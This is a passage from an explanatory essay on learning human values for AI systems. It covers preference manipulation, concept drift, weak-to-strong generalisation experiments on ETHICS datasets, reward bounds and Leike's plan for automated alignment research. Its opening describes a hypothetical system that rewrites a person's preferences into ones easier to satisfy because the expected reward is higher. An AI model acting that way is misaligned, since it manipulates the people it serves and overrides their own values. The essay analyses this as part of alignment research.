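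Developers could update the reference as people's values change, but an AI system may itself be causing the change. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a system that can either leave a person alone or replace the person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. Say that the person's present preferences, left alone, reach a value of 10. The replacements would reach 1,000, while the resulting behaviour would be worth only 5 by the original preferences. Even if the system gives the replacements just a 1% chance of being what the person really wants, it expects

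0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 ≈ 15

which is more than 10, so it changes the person. A cautious developer might therefore prefer a reference from before the system had any influence, but such a reference would also lack whatever people have since learned for themselves.

Values may shift inside the model too. When a system learns new concepts, it may no longer have exact equivalents of those it used when learning its goals. UK AISI suggests testing this by training a model with one set of concepts and switching it to a more compressed set at deployment. For example, if the compressed set merged "the patient agreed" with "the patient didn't object", a rule about consent would change meaning even though nobody had edited it.

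### Aiming for less than human values

Burns and colleagues don't try to recover human values in full. They follow an earlier plan by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, in which developers first align a model that can do alignment research, then test it and have it work out how to align far more capable systems. The plan rests on several assumptions, and two of them bear directly on values:

- **The concept is natural to the model.** The model has a concept such as honesty that is easy enough to elicit. The concept also extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does.
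- **Human values can wait.** Developers can avoid egregious catastrophes without first settling hard questions about what people value or how to combine the values of different people.

Burns and colleagues say that these assumptions may not hold and need testing. They suggest eliciting answers to narrower questions, such as whether a statement is true, whether an action follows the user's instructions, or whether a piece of code contains a backdoor. These questions at least have correct answers, which people can often confirm later. But people may still disagree about another of their questions, whether an action threatens human lives or well-being "in important ways". For example, mentioning a user's drinking might protect that person's well-being or intrude on it.

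Their experiment did include moral questions. Four of the 22 language datasets come from a collection called ETHICS and cover justice, duty, virtue and utilitarianism. In the duty task, for example, the model decides whether someone's excuse is valid. But for confidentiality, the plots label the datasets with randomly ordered numbers instead of names, so readers can't tell how students did on these four. Three of the four were also among the seven tasks in the prompting test, but the paper plots only averages for that test.

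EleutherAI's replication identifies its datasets but doesn't show whether a student can recover human values from flawed judgments. On three of the four ETHICS datasets, the teacher, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, where 1 means ranking every correct answer above every wrong one, so the student had almost nothing to recover. On the fourth, the student did better than its teacher. A teacher with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have mastered moral judgment, so the three near-perfect scores probably mean that something in the data revealed the answers.

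A system might also act safely without knowing exactly what people want. UK AISI asks whether a learner that can't identify the true reward function could find upper and lower limits on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. Suppose the learner can establish only that a cautious plan is worth between 4 and 5, an ambitious plan between 2 and 9, and a reckless plan between −100 and 20. If it chooses the plan with the highest lower limit, it takes the cautious one, giving up a possible larger gain to avoid a possible disaster.

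Behaviour alone can't supply such limits because, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every reward function is compatible with it. Further assumptions are needed, but they can be much weaker than a full theory of human values. For example, people who disagree about fairness, or about how blunt an assistant should be, can still agree that killing a large number of people is far worse than doing nothing.

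Leike defends the narrower aim on practical grounds. He thinks developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field. He also points out that PGR measures progress on weak-to-strong generalisation, so automated researchers can work on that problem even if nobody knows how to measure good judgment.

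A reader replying to Leike's essay questions whether good judgment can be set aside so easily. People who write research code constantly make small decisions that no test covers, such as what to plot and which odd result to re-examine. Human researchers make different mistakes and can catch each other's, but if copies of one model do most of the work, they may all overlook the same thing. The problem would grow as models surpass human ability, because there would be less human work to learn from and training would depend more on people's preferences between results they only partly understand.
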